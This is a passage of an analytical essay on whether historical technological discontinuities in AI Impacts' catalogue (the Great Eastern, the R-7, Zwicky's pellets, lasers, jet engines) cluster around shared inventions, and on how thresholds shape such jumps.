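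Grace points out that seven of the nine robust events since 1900 had happened by 1960. If the events were equally likely in every year from 1900 to 2020, about four and a half would be expected by 1960, and seven or more would happen by then about 9 percent of the time. This modest imbalance is hard to interpret because several trends stop before the present, so later jumps may be missing from the record. Transatlantic missiles are a partial exception. AI Impacts ended that series in 1957 because it believed that later missiles were not much faster, so the series probably missed no jump.

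The definition of a discontinuity also makes later events rarer in any trend that has sped up, because a record must be ten years ahead of the trend, and ten years of faster progress is a larger improvement. Airspeed records rose by about 16 miles per hour a year before the Fairey Delta 2 and by 129 afterwards. To be ten years ahead, a record had to exceed the expected speed by 160 miles per hour at the old rate and would have to exceed it by 1,290 at the new one, which is more than the Fairey Delta 2's record speed of 1,132. A trend can therefore improve quickly for decades without another discontinuity.

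Restricting the dates cannot correct for how the trends in the catalogue were chosen. People proposed developments they had heard of, and they may be more likely to remember those from wars or the early space age. If so, the list would contain too many events from those years even if jumps had occurred at a steady rate. Correcting for this would require a more random sample of trends, which Grace lists as a question for later work.

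## Do the events that fall close together share an invention?

Among the neighbouring events since 1850, only the rockets of the late 1950s look like a cluster. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the R-7, the first intercontinental missile. Two months later an American research rocket carried up explosives meant to shoot pellets into space, though the pellets may never have escaped Earth. Both events needed a high-altitude rocket, and they belong to different trends. In every other group, the events either have no recent invention in common or improved the same measure.

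An invention connects two events only if it was no more than a few decades old and neither event could have happened within about twenty years without it.

### Ships and telegraph cables, 1858 to 1866

The *Great Eastern* and HMS *Warrior* both depended on the iron hull, but they do not form a cluster, because Grace and her colleagues measured both against the same naval trend. Shipbuilders had made iron steamships since the 1820s, so the iron hull was recent enough to count as a shared invention. Long wooden hulls bend and leak at sea, and probably nobody could have built a wooden ship as large as either even by 1880. HMS *Howe*, a wooden warship that also dates from 1860, displaced 7,000 tons, compared with 9,180 for *Warrior* and about 32,000 for the *Great Eastern*.

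Iron made the *Great Eastern* possible, but its size came from a plan to reach Australia without refuelling. According to History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications' *Great Eastern*, the Eastern Steam Navigation Company formed in 1851 to profit from the trade and emigration that followed the discovery of gold there. After a rival won the mail contract the company needed, Brunel proposed a ship big enough to carry coal for the whole voyage, and the board adopted his scheme in July 1852. The builders scaled up familiar methods, riveting together about 30,000 iron plates by hand. Some of the work stretched those methods to the limit. The forge that made the 40-ton crankshaft had to build new furnaces and succeeded only on its third attempt, and launching the hull into the Thames took almost three months.

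Grace's remark that Brunel also designed *Warrior* appears to be mistaken. Naval histories credit the design to Isaac Watts, the Royal Navy's chief constructor. Brunel lived until 1859, the year before *Warrior*'s launch, so he could have designed it, but he spent his last years in poor health and struggling with the *Great Eastern*.

Steam connects all four events in the group, since steamships also laid both telegraph cables. But steam vessels had been in service for about half a century by 1858, too long to explain why the events came in one decade. Iron hulls were newer, but the first cable did not need them, since one of the ships that laid it, HMS *Agamemnon*, had a wooden hull. Henry Field, in *The Story of the Atlantic Telegraph*, names two elements that the project had to master, "the Sea and the Electric Current". The inventions that solved the electrical problem contributed nothing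 to the size of the *Great Eastern* or *Warrior*.

The remaining possible link is between the *Great Eastern* and the cable it laid in 1866. Grace thought it unlikely that the cable had needed such a large ship, but there is more evidence for a connection than she discusses. *The Great Eastern’s Transatlantic Cable* (2022), published by the trust that looks after Brunel's earlier ship SS *Great Britain*, describes the *Great Eastern* as the only vessel that could hold the whole cable. W. H. Russell, a journalist who wrote a book about the project, thought that storing the cable would have been "a very embarrassing" question without the ship.

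The ship clearly made the work easier, but that doesn't mean it was necessary. Several warships had shared the load in 1858, and a larger group could have carried a heavier cable. Someone might also have built a ship for the job. Brunel evidently considered this, since he made drawings and calculations for a "cable vessel" in about 1858.

Money was probably the greater obstacle. Grace notes that Cyrus Field could not raise enough capital for another attempt until 1864. The new cable then snapped in 1865, after the *Great Eastern* had laid more than 1,000 nautical miles of it. The ship returned in 1866 and finished a second line in fourteen days, and the crew later recovered and completed the broken one. The *Great Eastern* may have brought a lasting connection forward by some years, but twenty years would probably have been long enough to make one without the ship.

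If no other ship could have laid the cable before 1886, however, the *Great Eastern* and the cable are a good candidate for a cluster, because both needed the iron hull. They belong to different trends and came eight years apart.

The prospect of laying cables is very unlikely to have helped pay for the ship, a possibility Grace also considered. The contract of December 1853 already specified an iron ship 680 feet long, and according to SS Great Britain, Field set up his Atlantic telegraph company in 1856. The ship's commercial failure helped the cable, because after a handful of voyages as a passenger liner, the *Great Eastern* became available for cable work in 1864 at a fraction of what it had cost to build.

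The people behind the two projects did know one another. Field wrote to Brunel in November 1858 to ask how much the stern of a steamship rises and falls on an Atlantic crossing. Daniel Gooch joined Field's new company in 1864. He was a lifelong friend of Brunel, who had put him in charge of the Great Western Railway's locomotives in 1837. These ties somewhat support Grace's suggestion that the period suited people with expensive, risky plans.

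### The Paris Gun and the Atlantic flight, 1918 and 1919

The Paris Gun and the first non-stop Atlantic flight are both connected to the First World War, but they did not share a recent invention. The gun was an unusually powerful piece of artillery that could throw a 106-kilogram shell about 130 kilometres, and building it did not require aeroplanes. Progress in heavy guns also did not help produce the aeroplane Alcock and Brown needed, which had to stay in the air for about sixteen hours.

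During the war, Germany had a reason to bombard Paris from a great distance, and a shell has to climb very high to travel that far, so the altitude record was a side effect. AI Impacts found that every altitude record between nineteenth-century balloons and the space rockets of the 1950s apparently came from a German military project.

The war probably sped up the development of large aircraft but delayed the contest to fly across the Atlantic. A few weeks before Alcock and Brown's non-stop flight, another crew crossed in stages. That crew took more than ten days in all, although its longest leg covered over half the ocean in about fifteen hours. Several other teams were preparing to fly non-stop. Aeroplanes were so close to the necessary range that the year of the non-stop crossing depended largely on when peace returned. Even without the war, someone would very likely have made it by 1939.

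### New York in 1931

The George Washington Bridge and the Empire State Building both opened in New York in 1931, though only the bridge is a robust discontinuity. Its main span of 3,500 feet was nearly double the previous record. The building was 10 to 19 years ahead, depending on the measure of height.

Both structures needed steel, but builders had been able to buy cheap steel for more than half a century, so it cannot explain why the two opened in the same year. The bridge also used a newer idea that was no use for building a tower. Its designer, Othmar Ammann, relied on deflection theory, which holds that the deck of a very long suspension bridge can be thin in proportion to its length because its own weight helps to keep it steady. According to a description that Grace quotes, his deck was about 350 times as long as it was thick, when the usual ratio for suspension bridges was about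 60.

A likelier common factor is money. A public authority built the bridge and private investors paid for the building, but both projects took shape in New York during the boom of the late 1920s. The city was rich and offered unusual rewards for building on this scale. Land in Manhattan was expensive, which favored tall buildings, and huge numbers of people wanted to cross the river between the city and New Jersey. In 2016 the bridge was still the world's busiest for motor vehicles.

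### The Second World War

Six events date from 1941 to 1945, but only the nuclear weapons event is robust. Nuclear weapons needed fission, which scientists discovered in 1938. The two V-2 flights needed the liquid-fuel rocket, which first flew in 1926. Niobium nitride, a superconductor, came out of three decades of research on how materials behave near absolute zero. The other two events were the argon flash, an explosion that drives a shock wave through argon gas and makes it glow intensely, and the Lockheed Constellation, a fast airliner with piston engines.

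Some of these technologies overlapped, but not in ways that would make a cluster. The Nagasaki bomb used chemical explosives to compress its plutonium, and argon flashes use them too, but such explosives dated from the nineteenth century. The Constellation had the same type of engine as the B-29 bombers that dropped the nuclear weapons. That engine did not contribute to the jump in explosive power per unit of weight, which does not depend on how the weapon travels.

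Wartime spending connects fewer of the events than their dates suggest. The V-2 and the nuclear weapons were both large government projects, but on opposite sides of the war. AI Impacts reports that the German army became interested in rockets in the 1930s as long-range artillery to replace the Paris Gun, which the Treaty of Versailles had banned, so the war expanded an effort that already existed. Niobium nitride had no obvious military use.

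Nuclear weapons also arrived abruptly for reasons that don't apply to rockets or airliners. Grace points out that scientists seem to have recognised the possibility of nuclear weapons only when it was already worth pursuing on a huge scale. A nuclear chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. Both help to explain why no series of weaker nuclear explosives came first.

### The missile and the pellets, 1957

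The Fairey Delta 2 set its airspeed record in March 1956, close to the two events of 1957, but it has little else in common with them. It depended on the jet engine, which neither the R-7 nor the pellets used. Governments funded all three during the Cold War, but for different purposes.

The R-7 and the pellets are harder to separate. By Grace's estimate, the missile cut the minimum time for delivering a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. The pellets reached their reported speed by a different method, shaped charges. These are explosives with a metal-lined hollow that focuses the blast, which squeezes the lining into a very fast jet. Armies had used them against tanks in the Second World War.

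In *The First Shots Into Interplanetary Space*, Zwicky (1958) says that he first proposed firing shaped charges from a rocket in 1946. He wanted to study the upper atmosphere with artificial meteors of known composition, but he also noted that some of the particles might escape the Earth. On 16 October 1957 a small research rocket called an Aerobee took off from New Mexico with three charges in its nose, each from a different team. Time magazine reported that each charge weighed two to five pounds. The nose separated after 55 seconds, coasted upwards and turned over. The charges exploded 36 seconds later, at a height of about 85 kilometres.

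Cameras recorded two bright tracks, and Zwicky calculated that the particles in the brighter one were moving at 15 kilometres a second or more, above the 11.2 needed to escape the Earth. Kinetic energy increases with the square of speed, so at 15 kilometres a second the particles had about 1.8 times the energy they needed (15² ÷ 11.2²). He estimated that the thin air above would take away less than a hundredth of that energy.

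#### Whether both needed the rocket

The Aerobee lifted the charges, which gave the pellets nearly all their speed. The rocket peaked at only 114 kilometres on that flight. The record at the time was about 1,300 kilometres, which AI Impacts credits to the R-7 with some uncertainty. But the rocket was necessary because the air at lower altitudes would have slowed the pellets too much. The US Navy had sponsored successful tests from balloons in 1955, but balloons could not reach 85 kilometres.

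The high-altitude rocket, whatever its fuel, is a safer choice for the shared invention than the liquid-fuel rocket. The first high-altitude rocket, the V-2, flew successfully only fifteen years before the events of 1957, and neither event could have happened by 1977 without some rocket of this kind. With the shared invention so described, the pair meets the definition of a cluster. The R-7 and the Aerobee's main stage both burned liquid fuel, but it is doubtful that the liquid-fuel rocket qualifies if the twenty-year rule is applied strictly. The United States flew a solid-fuel intercontinental missile, Minuteman, in 1961, and a solid-fuel rocket could probably have lifted a few kilograms of explosive to 85 kilometres well before 1977.

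#### Why they came two months apart

The pellets could have flown much earlier. In December 1946 Zwicky's team put shaped charges on a captured V-2 that climbed to 188 kilometres, but the charges did not go off. Drew Ex Machina's *Fritz Zwicky's Solar Orbiting Pellets* (2017) suggests a wiring error. Several experts then argued that the idea would not work, and for ten years Zwicky could not get the funds and permission to try again. Smithsonian Magazine's *In 1957, Two Tiny Pellets Were the First Man-made Objects to Escape* mentions a launch planned for 1953, which the organisers cancelled as too dangerous.

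Zwicky finally got his chance in the late summer of 1957, when Maurice Dubin, an Air Force researcher, told him that an Aerobee due to fly around 15 October had spare room. The offer came before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on 4 October, so the experiment was not a response to it. There is also no sign that the R-7 test in August influenced the offer.

High-altitude rockets therefore made both events possible but did not cause them to happen in the same year. If the 1946 attempt had sent pellets into space, the two events would have been eleven years apart, too far apart to count as a cluster under the ten-year limit. That attempt might have failed even with working charges, because the team had set them to fire between 37 and 55 kilometres up, where the air is much thicker. But the V-2 went far higher, so the rocket did not limit the experiment.

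#### Whether the pellets escaped

The pellets may not have gone into space. AI Impacts wrote in 2020 that it had found nobody disputing the claim that they did, but the astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell had already disputed it in *Zwicky's Pellets* (2017). He relies on a 1961 analysis by Richard McCrosky of the Smithsonian Astrophysical Observatory, which attributed the two visible tracks to the other teams' charges. According to McDowell, the particles from those charges did not glow by themselves, so cameras would have seen them only as they burned up on the way down. The fastest reached 14.4 kilometres a second, but not in a direction that would have taken them into space.

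Zwicky's account conflicts with this. He wrote that both jets clearly travelled upwards. He also expected particles from the fastest charge, which Thomas Poulter of Stanford University had supplied, to glow even in a vacuum, because their aluminium would react with gases from the explosion. If he was right, the glow does not prove that the particles were falling.

McDowell also thinks the air at 80 kilometres might have melted the pellets even if they were heading upwards, but he admits that he doesn't know how to do that calculation. In 2017 he attributed one of the tracks to the charge from John Rinehart's team, but in Hutchison (2022), *65 years ago, astronomy's most colorful character made a bold interplanetary claim*, he says that Rinehart's experiment probably failed.

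Still, the claim rests almost entirely on Zwicky's own analysis. McDowell says that Zwicky never published a scientific paper on the experiment, and the photographic plates that could settle the claim probably no longer exist. Drew Ex Machina and Smithsonian Magazine both accept that the pellets escaped, but neither offers independent measurements. The evidence for the escape seems too weak to support a cluster.

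#### What remains without the pellets

Removing the pellets may strengthen the case for a cluster around rockets. In Hutchison's article, McDowell names the Soviet probe Luna 1 as the first object to enter orbit around the sun. A version of the R-7 with an extra upper stage launched it in January 1959. If Luna 1 were the jump in altitude, both jumps would have used nearly the same rocket. But AI Impacts did not work out which probe would be the jump without the pellets, so it might be another early one.

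Yuri Gagarin's 1961 flight also used a rocket from the R-7 family. The record for the greatest height reached by a person was separate from the other two, because the X-15, a rocket-powered aeroplane, held it just before his flight. Gagarin's flight and the R-7 test therefore meet the definition of a cluster even without the pellets or Luna 1. The weak point is still Gagarin's lead, which is too small to count if the forecast is based only on the X-15's progress.

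Nuclear weapons help explain why the Soviet Union built such a large rocket. A V-2 with a conventional warhead could destroy a few buildings at most, so sending one across an ocean would have been a very expensive way to do little damage, whereas a nuclear warhead could destroy a city. A rocket that could carry a heavy warhead that far could also put smaller objects into space. But the bomb does not belong in the cluster, because it was not part of the rocket and came twelve years before the R-7. The bomb also created no demand for Zwicky's experiment, though the Air Force sponsored the flight.

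### Ceramic superconductors, 1986 to 1988

The three superconductor records of 1986 to 1988 all came from one discovery. Physicists had explained superconductivity in 1957 with BCS theory, which they thought ruled out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. Most known superconductors were metals and alloys, but from 1983 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller concentrated on oxides containing copper and rare earth metals. In 1986 they found a ceramic that superconducted at around the supposed limit.

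That first material surprised physicists mainly because of what it was made of. It was 26 years ahead of the temperature trend, but the trend was too uneven for Grace to call the jump robust. Researchers then tried related compounds, known as cuprates because they contain copper. YBa2Cu3O7 raised the record to 93 kelvin in 1987, and another cuprate reached 105 in 1988. By the end of that year the record was about 125.

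The cuprates easily pass the twenty-year rule, because two more decades at the earlier pace would have added only about 8 degrees. No other group has such a clear common cause, but all three records are on the same measure, so they don't count as a cluster.

| Events | Common factor | Cluster? |
|---|---|---|
| *Great Eastern* and *Warrior*, 1858–1860 | Iron hulls | No, both belong to one trend |
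| *Great Eastern* and the Atlantic cables, 1858–1866 | Steamships, and promoters who knew one another | No, steam was too old and other ships could have laid the cables |
| Paris Gun and Atlantic flight, 1918–1919 | First World War | No |
| George Washington Bridge and Empire State Building, 1931 | Steel and New York money | No, steel was too old |
| Niobium nitride, V-2, argon flash, nuclear weapons and Constellation, 1941–1945 | War, for some of them | No |
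| Fairey Delta 2 and R-7, 1956–1957 | Cold War | No |
| R-7 and pellets, 1957 | High-altitude rockets | Yes if the pellets escaped, which is doubtful |
| R-7 and Gagarin's flight, 1957–1961 | The R-7 family of rockets | Yes if Gagarin's lead is robust |
| Three ceramic superconductors, 1986–1988 | Discovery of the cuprates | No, all belong to one trend |

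## Why would one invention produce jumps decades apart?

The laser and the jet engine each affected at least three of the trends that AI Impacts followed, but the effects were spread over decades, from 1960 to 1999 for the laser and from 1945 to 1974 for the jet engine. Different uses of an invention have different requirements, and engineers usually meet them at different times. Meeting the requirements for a use may not make the trend jump, and often the trend only starts to improve faster.

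### The laser

Theodore Maiman operated the first laser in 1960. Its most direct effect was on light intensity, the power that light delivers to a given area. Grace estimates that the record intensity for artificial light rose by about half a percent a year until around 1943, and then by an average of 90 percent a year for the next 65 years. The first big step in this acceleration came before the laser, with the argon flash of 1943, which Manhattan Project scientists developed to photograph explosions at high speed.

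AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* gives the later rate as 190 percent a year, which is probably a mistake. At that rate, intensity would have grown by a factor of about 10³⁰ in 65 years, but according to the same page, the best lasers are only 10¹⁶ times as intense as an argon flash. Grace's figure of 90 percent fits much better. Someone may have read a yearly factor of 1.9 as an increase of 190 percent.

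The first laser does not count as a discontinuity, partly because the argon flash had already raised the expected pace of progress. The flash was about 45 times as intense as the best lamp of 1936, which implies growth of roughly 70 percent a year. To be ten years ahead of that pace in 1960, a laser would have needed to be more than two million times as intense as the flash.

AI Impacts found that the maximum intensity of light doubled every four months on average in the fifteen years after the first laser. Older light sources became more intense mainly by getting hotter, and focusing cannot make their light more intense than it is at the source. A laser amplifies light in an orderly way, so it can put a great deal of energy into a very short pulse and focus it on a tiny spot without becoming extremely hot.

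The effect on telecommunications took longer because it needed better glass. Optical fibres in the 1960s lost about 90 percent of the light entering them within a few metres. Hecht's *Birth and Growth of the Fiber-Optic Communications Industry* reports that Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, spent the decade trying to send laser beams through buried hollow tubes instead. In August 1970, researchers at the glass company Corning made a fibre in which at least 1 percent of the light survived a kilometre. Lightwave's *Optical fiber spans 30 years* dates the first large commercial order to almost thirteen years later and attributes it to the deregulation of American telecommunications in 1982.

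The laser had to improve too. Fibre Systems' *going gold* also gives 1970 as the year lasers became practical for long-distance communication, and says the breakthrough depended on meeting five separate requirements. Alexander (1997), in *Optical Communications*, dates the demonstration of long-lived semiconductor lasers, the small kind used in fibre systems, to the 1980s.

When fibre entered service, its lead over copper was too small to count as a jump. The first commercial design carried 45 megabits a second over 10 kilometres before equipment had to renew the signal, so its capacity times distance was 450 megabit-kilometres a second. The best copper cable carried 274 megabits a second over about 1 kilometre, or about 274 megabit-kilometres a second.

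Fibre then improved much faster than copper had. AI Impacts estimates that the measure was growing by about 11 percent a year around the time of copper cables, whereas the best laboratory results for fibre roughly doubled every year from 1975 to 2000. Fantone says in *Reflecting on 50 Years of Fiber Optics* that the growth rate "soared" from the late 1970s. But on the steepening curve that AI Impacts preferred, the change around 1977 continues the earlier trend.

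The laser's most recent effect in the catalogue was on slow light, which is usually measured by the group index, the speed of light in a vacuum divided by the speed of a light pulse in a material. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in slow light technology* (2020) starts the modern record in 1962, when Q-switching first allowed lasers to produce suitably short pulses. The two jumps came much later, in 1995 and 1999, and neither was robust. The 1999 experiment slowed light to about 17 metres a second.

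The experiments on slowing light needed lasers, but lasers do not explain why the jumps came in the 1990s. Materials that slow light strongly also tend to absorb it, so progress depended on new ways of making them transparent. AI Impacts adds that slowing light was not a major research goal before the mid-1990s.

### The jet engine

Engineers in Britain and Germany ran the first jet engines on test benches in 1937. Jet aircraft took the official airspeed record in 1945 and kept beating it without a discontinuity until the Fairey Delta 2 in 1956. The previous record, 822 miles per hour, was also set by a jet, so the jump came from a better jet, nineteen years after the engine first ran. According to the RAF Museum's *Fairey Delta 2*, Britain's Ministry of Supply had ordered a supersonic research aircraft because the country had fallen far behind in the late 1940s. The Delta 2 had triangular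 wings and an afterburner, which burns extra fuel in the exhaust for more thrust.

The airspeed record also began rising faster at this point. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* gives a later rate of 129 miles per hour a year, but this includes the jump itself because it starts from the record before the Fairey Delta 2. Without the jump, the rate was about 100 miles per hour a year, still six times the old rate.

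A jet car first set a land speed record in 1963, when Craig Breedlove drove *Spirit of America* at 407 miles per hour. The international motoring federation did not accept the record because the car had three wheels and its engine did not drive them. In December 1964, the federation agreed with its motorcycling counterpart to recognise any vehicle that ran on wheels. AI Impacts found that the record rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year until the second jet car appeared in 1964, then by 164 a year through 1965. The first jet car did not produce a discontinuity, and later ones did only if the series is split into separate trend lines.

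A jet airliner set a transatlantic passenger record of 486 knots in 1958, which again was not a jump. Concorde was 19 years ahead of the trend in 1973 and the SR-71 spy plane was 21 years ahead in 1974, though neither lead is robust. AI Impacts found no records between 1958 and 1973, so some may be missing. But the fastest subsonic crossing, in 1979, was much slower than Concorde. Even if an aircraft had reached that subsonic speed in 1965, Concorde would still have been about twenty years ahead.

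The table gives the number of years from the invention to its first appearance in each record, and to its first jump of at least ten years.

| Invention | Trend | First appearance | Years after invention | First jump | Years after invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser, 1960 | Light intensity | 1960 | 0 | None | |
| Laser, 1960 | Telecommunications capacity | About 1977 | 17 | None | |
| Laser, 1960 | Slow light | 1962 | 2 | 1995 | 35 |
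| Jet engine, 1937 | Airspeed | 1945 | 8 | 1956 | 19 |
| Jet engine, 1937 | Land speed | 1963 | 26 | 1964, if the series is split | 27 |
| Jet engine, 1937 | Atlantic passenger speed | 1958 | 21 | 1973 | 36 |

The invention's first appearance produced no jump in any of the six trends. For slow light, a jump was impossible because there was no earlier trend to compare against. The other five cases suggest that new technologies often perform about as well as the old ones when they first appear in a record, and pull ahead later.

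The lags also depend on how soon someone made the invention after it became possible. Charles Townes, who helped invent the laser, thought someone could have built one by 1930, because physicists already understood the principles. If someone had, every lag in the first three rows could have been up to thirty years longer.

### How a threshold turns gradual progress into a jump

By contrast, the first non-stop Atlantic flight and the first intercontinental missile were each far ahead of the trend as soon as that kind of machine entered the record. Grace's explanation is that a technology must reach a threshold on one quality before it counts on another measure at all.

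An aeroplane had to fly about 1,600 miles to cross the Atlantic nonstop. The Wright Flyer of 1903 could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. Grace calculates that if it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. Even this comparison favours the aeroplane, because it uses the Flyer's momentary top speed but the liner's average over a whole voyage.

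Aeroplanes became faster over the next sixteen years, but this had no effect on the Atlantic record while their range was too short. By 1919, Alcock and Brown could average 106 knots. The fastest liners had gained about 0.22 knots a year since 1841 and had reached 26 knots in 1909, ten years earlier. The size of the jump is therefore:

(106 − 26) ÷ 0.22 − 10 ≈ 350 years

All the speed aeroplanes had gained since 1903 entered the record on one day. If they had been able to cross the ocean from the start, the record would have shown the same progress as a series of smaller improvements.

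With a ballistic missile, range and speed are closely linked. The missile flies without power for most of the journey, like a thrown stone, so it can only go far if it is already moving fast when its engines stop. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, its greatest possible range is:

R = v² ÷ g

Here v is the launch speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A range of 1,600 miles requires a launch speed of about 5 kilometres a second. At the best launch angle, 45 degrees, the horizontal part of that speed is about 7,000 knots, which agrees with Grace's estimate.

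The fastest earlier crossing in the payload series was 288 knots, so any missile that made the crossing would have been far ahead of the trend. AI Impacts used the same physics to check whether uncertainty about the R-7's speed could remove the jump. To be less than a hundred years ahead, the missile would have needed a horizontal speed below 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres.

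A discontinuity was still not inevitable. Grace points out that there would have been none if rockets had improved only at the same rate as aircraft, because aircraft would have been about as fast as missiles by the time a missile could cross the ocean. She also thinks someone following the two trends could have predicted the jump. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and people could calculate the speed a rocket would need to cross the ocean.

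Thresholds may help explain why the Atlantic appears so often in the catalogue. Four of the ten large robust events are jumps in the speed of crossing it. Two of these are the telegraph cables, which had to reach the far shore before they could carry a message, although telegraphs had already worked on land for about two decades. Grace says she has not answered the question of whether this pattern is common. The four events are limited evidence because they all involve the same ocean.

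### How far apart the uses come

A simple model shows how thresholds can spread out the effects of one invention. Suppose that a vehicle's range starts at r₀ and grows at a constant rate h. If use *i* requires a range of Rᵢ, the vehicle becomes suitable for it after this many years:

tᵢ = ln(Rᵢ ÷ r₀) ÷ h

For example, suppose a vehicle has a range of 100 miles that doubles every two years, so that h is ln 2 ÷ 2, or about 0.35. Three uses need ranges of 200, 1,600 and 6,400 miles. These take one, four and six doublings, so the vehicle enters the three uses after 2, 8 and 12 years. The table shows how the dates change if progress is faster or slower.

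| Time for range to double | 200 miles | 1,600 miles | 6,400 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.5 years | 2 years | 3 years |
| 2 years | 2 years | 8 years | 12 years |
| 10 years | 10 years | 40 years | 60 years |

The gap between two uses is ln(Rⱼ ÷ Rᵢ) ÷ h, so it depends only on the ratio of the two thresholds and the speed of progress. If range doubles every two years, two uses will arrive within ten years of each other if one needs no more than 32 times the range of the other. If range doubles every ten years, one can need no more than twice the range of the other to arrive within the same ten years. Jumps therefore cluster only when the thresholds are close or the technology is improving very quickly.

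Early aeroplanes improved so quickly that they could have produced a cluster of discontinuities if the catalogue had measured more of their uses and each use had had a slower technology to overtake. The longest flight of 1903 covered 852 feet, and aeroplanes could cross the Atlantic less than sixteen years later, so their range doubled about every fourteen months on average. At that pace, two uses would have come only about six years apart even if one required 32 times the range of the other.

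Most uses of an invention have several requirements, and the jump comes only when the last one is met. Lasers bright enough for communication were not useful for it until someone made clear glass fibre, and slow light also depended on the development of transparent materials. Some requirements are not technical, such as the changes to American telecommunications law and land speed rules. Because these other requirements differ between uses, the jumps can be further apart than the model implies.

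In any search for clusters, a late jump is harder to credit to the shared invention, because the longer a use takes to appear, the more likely it is that some later invention was decisive. By 1995, for example, the laser was 35 years old, and newer methods for making materials transparent explain the timing of the jump much better.

### Faster growth without a jump

Crossing a threshold produces a jump only if the new technology is already well ahead on the measure in question. Fibre was not, so the telecommunications record continued from roughly the same level and then rose more steeply. The same thing can happen without a threshold. Grace gives the example of rockets whose altitude rises steadily while something else holds a higher but slower-growing record. Once the rockets overtake it, the record starts to rise faster. AI Impacts found that the altitude of gun shells rose at a fairly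 steady rate for much of the nineteenth century but stayed well below that of balloons until around 1900.

The printing press also seems to have changed the growth rate of European book production more clearly than its level. The doubling time fell from 104 years to 43 after the press appeared, according to AI Impacts. The jump in output at about that time was not much larger than others in nearby centuries.

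Grace noticed sharp changes in growth rate in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She warns that this quick count may be slightly wrong. If the connection is real, she argues, anyone who sees a jump should expect more fast progress.

Some of this overlap comes from the scoring method, because AI Impacts does not adopt a faster rate straight away. Suppose that a trend has been rising by g units a year and switches to a faster rate, G, just after a record. If the next record comes T years later, the method will report a discontinuity of:

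T × (G ÷ g − 1) years

If growth becomes ten times as fast and the next record comes two years later, that record is an 18-year discontinuity, even though the trend only became steeper and did not jump. Land speed is a more extreme case. Its growth rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year, so a record set just seven weeks after the previous one would produce a discontinuity of about 12 years.

This does not explain every case. The Fairey Delta 2 broke a record that was about seven months old, and the faster growth that followed would account for only three or four of its 19 years, so the rest was a real jump. But when sparse records and a sharp acceleration coincide, a discontinuity is almost guaranteed, so the figure of 14 out of 15 is weaker evidence than it looks.

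Looking for clusters of changes in growth rate would include cases that a list of jumps omits. The laser's first appearances in light intensity and telecommunications produced no discontinuities, but both trends were soon improving much faster. A change in growth rate also lasts for years, so identifying one depends less on whether a single record was an outlier.

But the dates are harder to establish. A jump happens in a particular year, whereas AI Impacts can only say that light intensity began growing faster sometime between the arc lamps of the 1930s and the lasers of the 1960s. That range is too wide to tell whether two changes came within ten years of each other. Grace also asks whether the changes she noticed were sudden or gradual.

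Growth can speed up for reasons other than an invention. The capacity of cables across the Atlantic grew unusually fast between 1996 and 2001, then stagnated for about fifteen years. AI Impacts suspects that heavy investment during the dot-com bubble caused this. Someone searching for clusters would have to rule out such causes for every change in growth rate, as they would for every jump.

The closest match among the changes described here is between the airspeed record in 1956 and the land speed record in 1964. These are separate trends, but the changes came eight years apart and jet engines powered the record-breakers in both. Both trends also have jumps at about those times if the land speed series is split into several lines.

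The airspeed record probably needed the jet engine. Rocket aircraft could fly faster, but bombers carried the fastest ones into the air, and the series includes only aircraft that could take off under their own power. The case for land speed is weaker because a rocket-powered car took that record in 1970. The acceleration in land speed could probably have happened within twenty years without jets, so the two records fail the test for a shared enabling invention. The advances in light intensity and telecommunications depended more clearly on the laser, but they began about seventeen years apart.

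## Could this record have shown clusters if they had existed?

The catalogue's researchers could easily have missed clusters, because they looked for jumps one trend at a time and did not follow inventions from one field to the next. The lack of clear clusters is therefore only weak evidence that clusters don't exist, though it is stronger evidence that they aren't very common.

### How trends entered the record

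AI Impacts examined about ninety suggested jumps one by one. In its example, someone reports that fishing hooks became radically stronger in 1997. The researchers might then look for data on the strength of hooks, their yearly cost and the number of fish one hook could catch, all of which are measures of fishing. If a new alloy had made the hooks stronger, the procedure would not have led anyone to check other products that might use it, such as surgical needles or piano wire.

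The reward for new examples had the same focus. According to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, sources for a submission would ideally include "at least one time series of success on a particular metric". Someone who noticed one invention changing five fields would have had to split the observation into separate entries.

The researchers kept a suggestion only if they could find data for it, and they never finished investigating about fifty of the suggestions. AI Impacts' *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress* (2020) is meant to list these fifty but has only 23 entries, two of which repeat others. Thirteen entries give little more than a measure, a suggested cause and the words "We have not investigated."

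One of those thirteen could form a cluster with nuclear weapons. Someone suggested that nuclear power produced a jump in how long a submarine could stay submerged. The first nuclear submarine, USS *Nautilus*, put to sea in January 1955, nine and a half years after the first nuclear weapons. Both needed fission, which was still a recent discovery, and no battery or chemical fuel was likely to match a reactor's endurance under water by 1975. The measures are also separate, since the earlier records belonged to chemical explosives and diesel-electric submarines. If submerged endurance did jump in 1955, the pair would fall just inside the ten-year limit.

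It is uncertain whether submarines' underwater endurance jumped. Diesel submarines with snorkels, tubes that draw in air from the surface, could already stay below for weeks, so the answer depends on whether those voyages count as submerged. Still, underwater endurance is the most promising candidate to form a cluster with nuclear weapons, the catalogue's largest robust jump of modern times, and it is on a list of things that nobody checked.

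The same list includes the fast Fourier transform (a quick way to split a signal into its frequencies), the MP3 audio format, and a reported jump in video compression around 2003. These use related mathematics but span almost forty years, so they are a less promising group.

### Setting aside similar measures

AI Impacts advises against studying a measure very close to one already known to jump, which prevents one machine from looking like a cluster. But two measures may also be closely related because they depend on the same invention. For example, the energy in a kilogram of explosive sounds nearly identical to the energy in a kilogram of fuel. Before fission, bombs contained chemical explosives and ships burned coal or oil, so a better explosive didn't increase a ship's range. A researcher who had already recorded the jump in explosives might reasonably skip fuel, and would then miss a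 separate use of fission.

The advice also applies only after a jump has been found. It removes measures close to jumps but keeps measures close to smooth trends, which lowers the chance of finding a second jump from the same cause. The effect was probably small, because the researchers applied the advice loosely and kept submarine endurance on their list.

### The chance of catching a cluster

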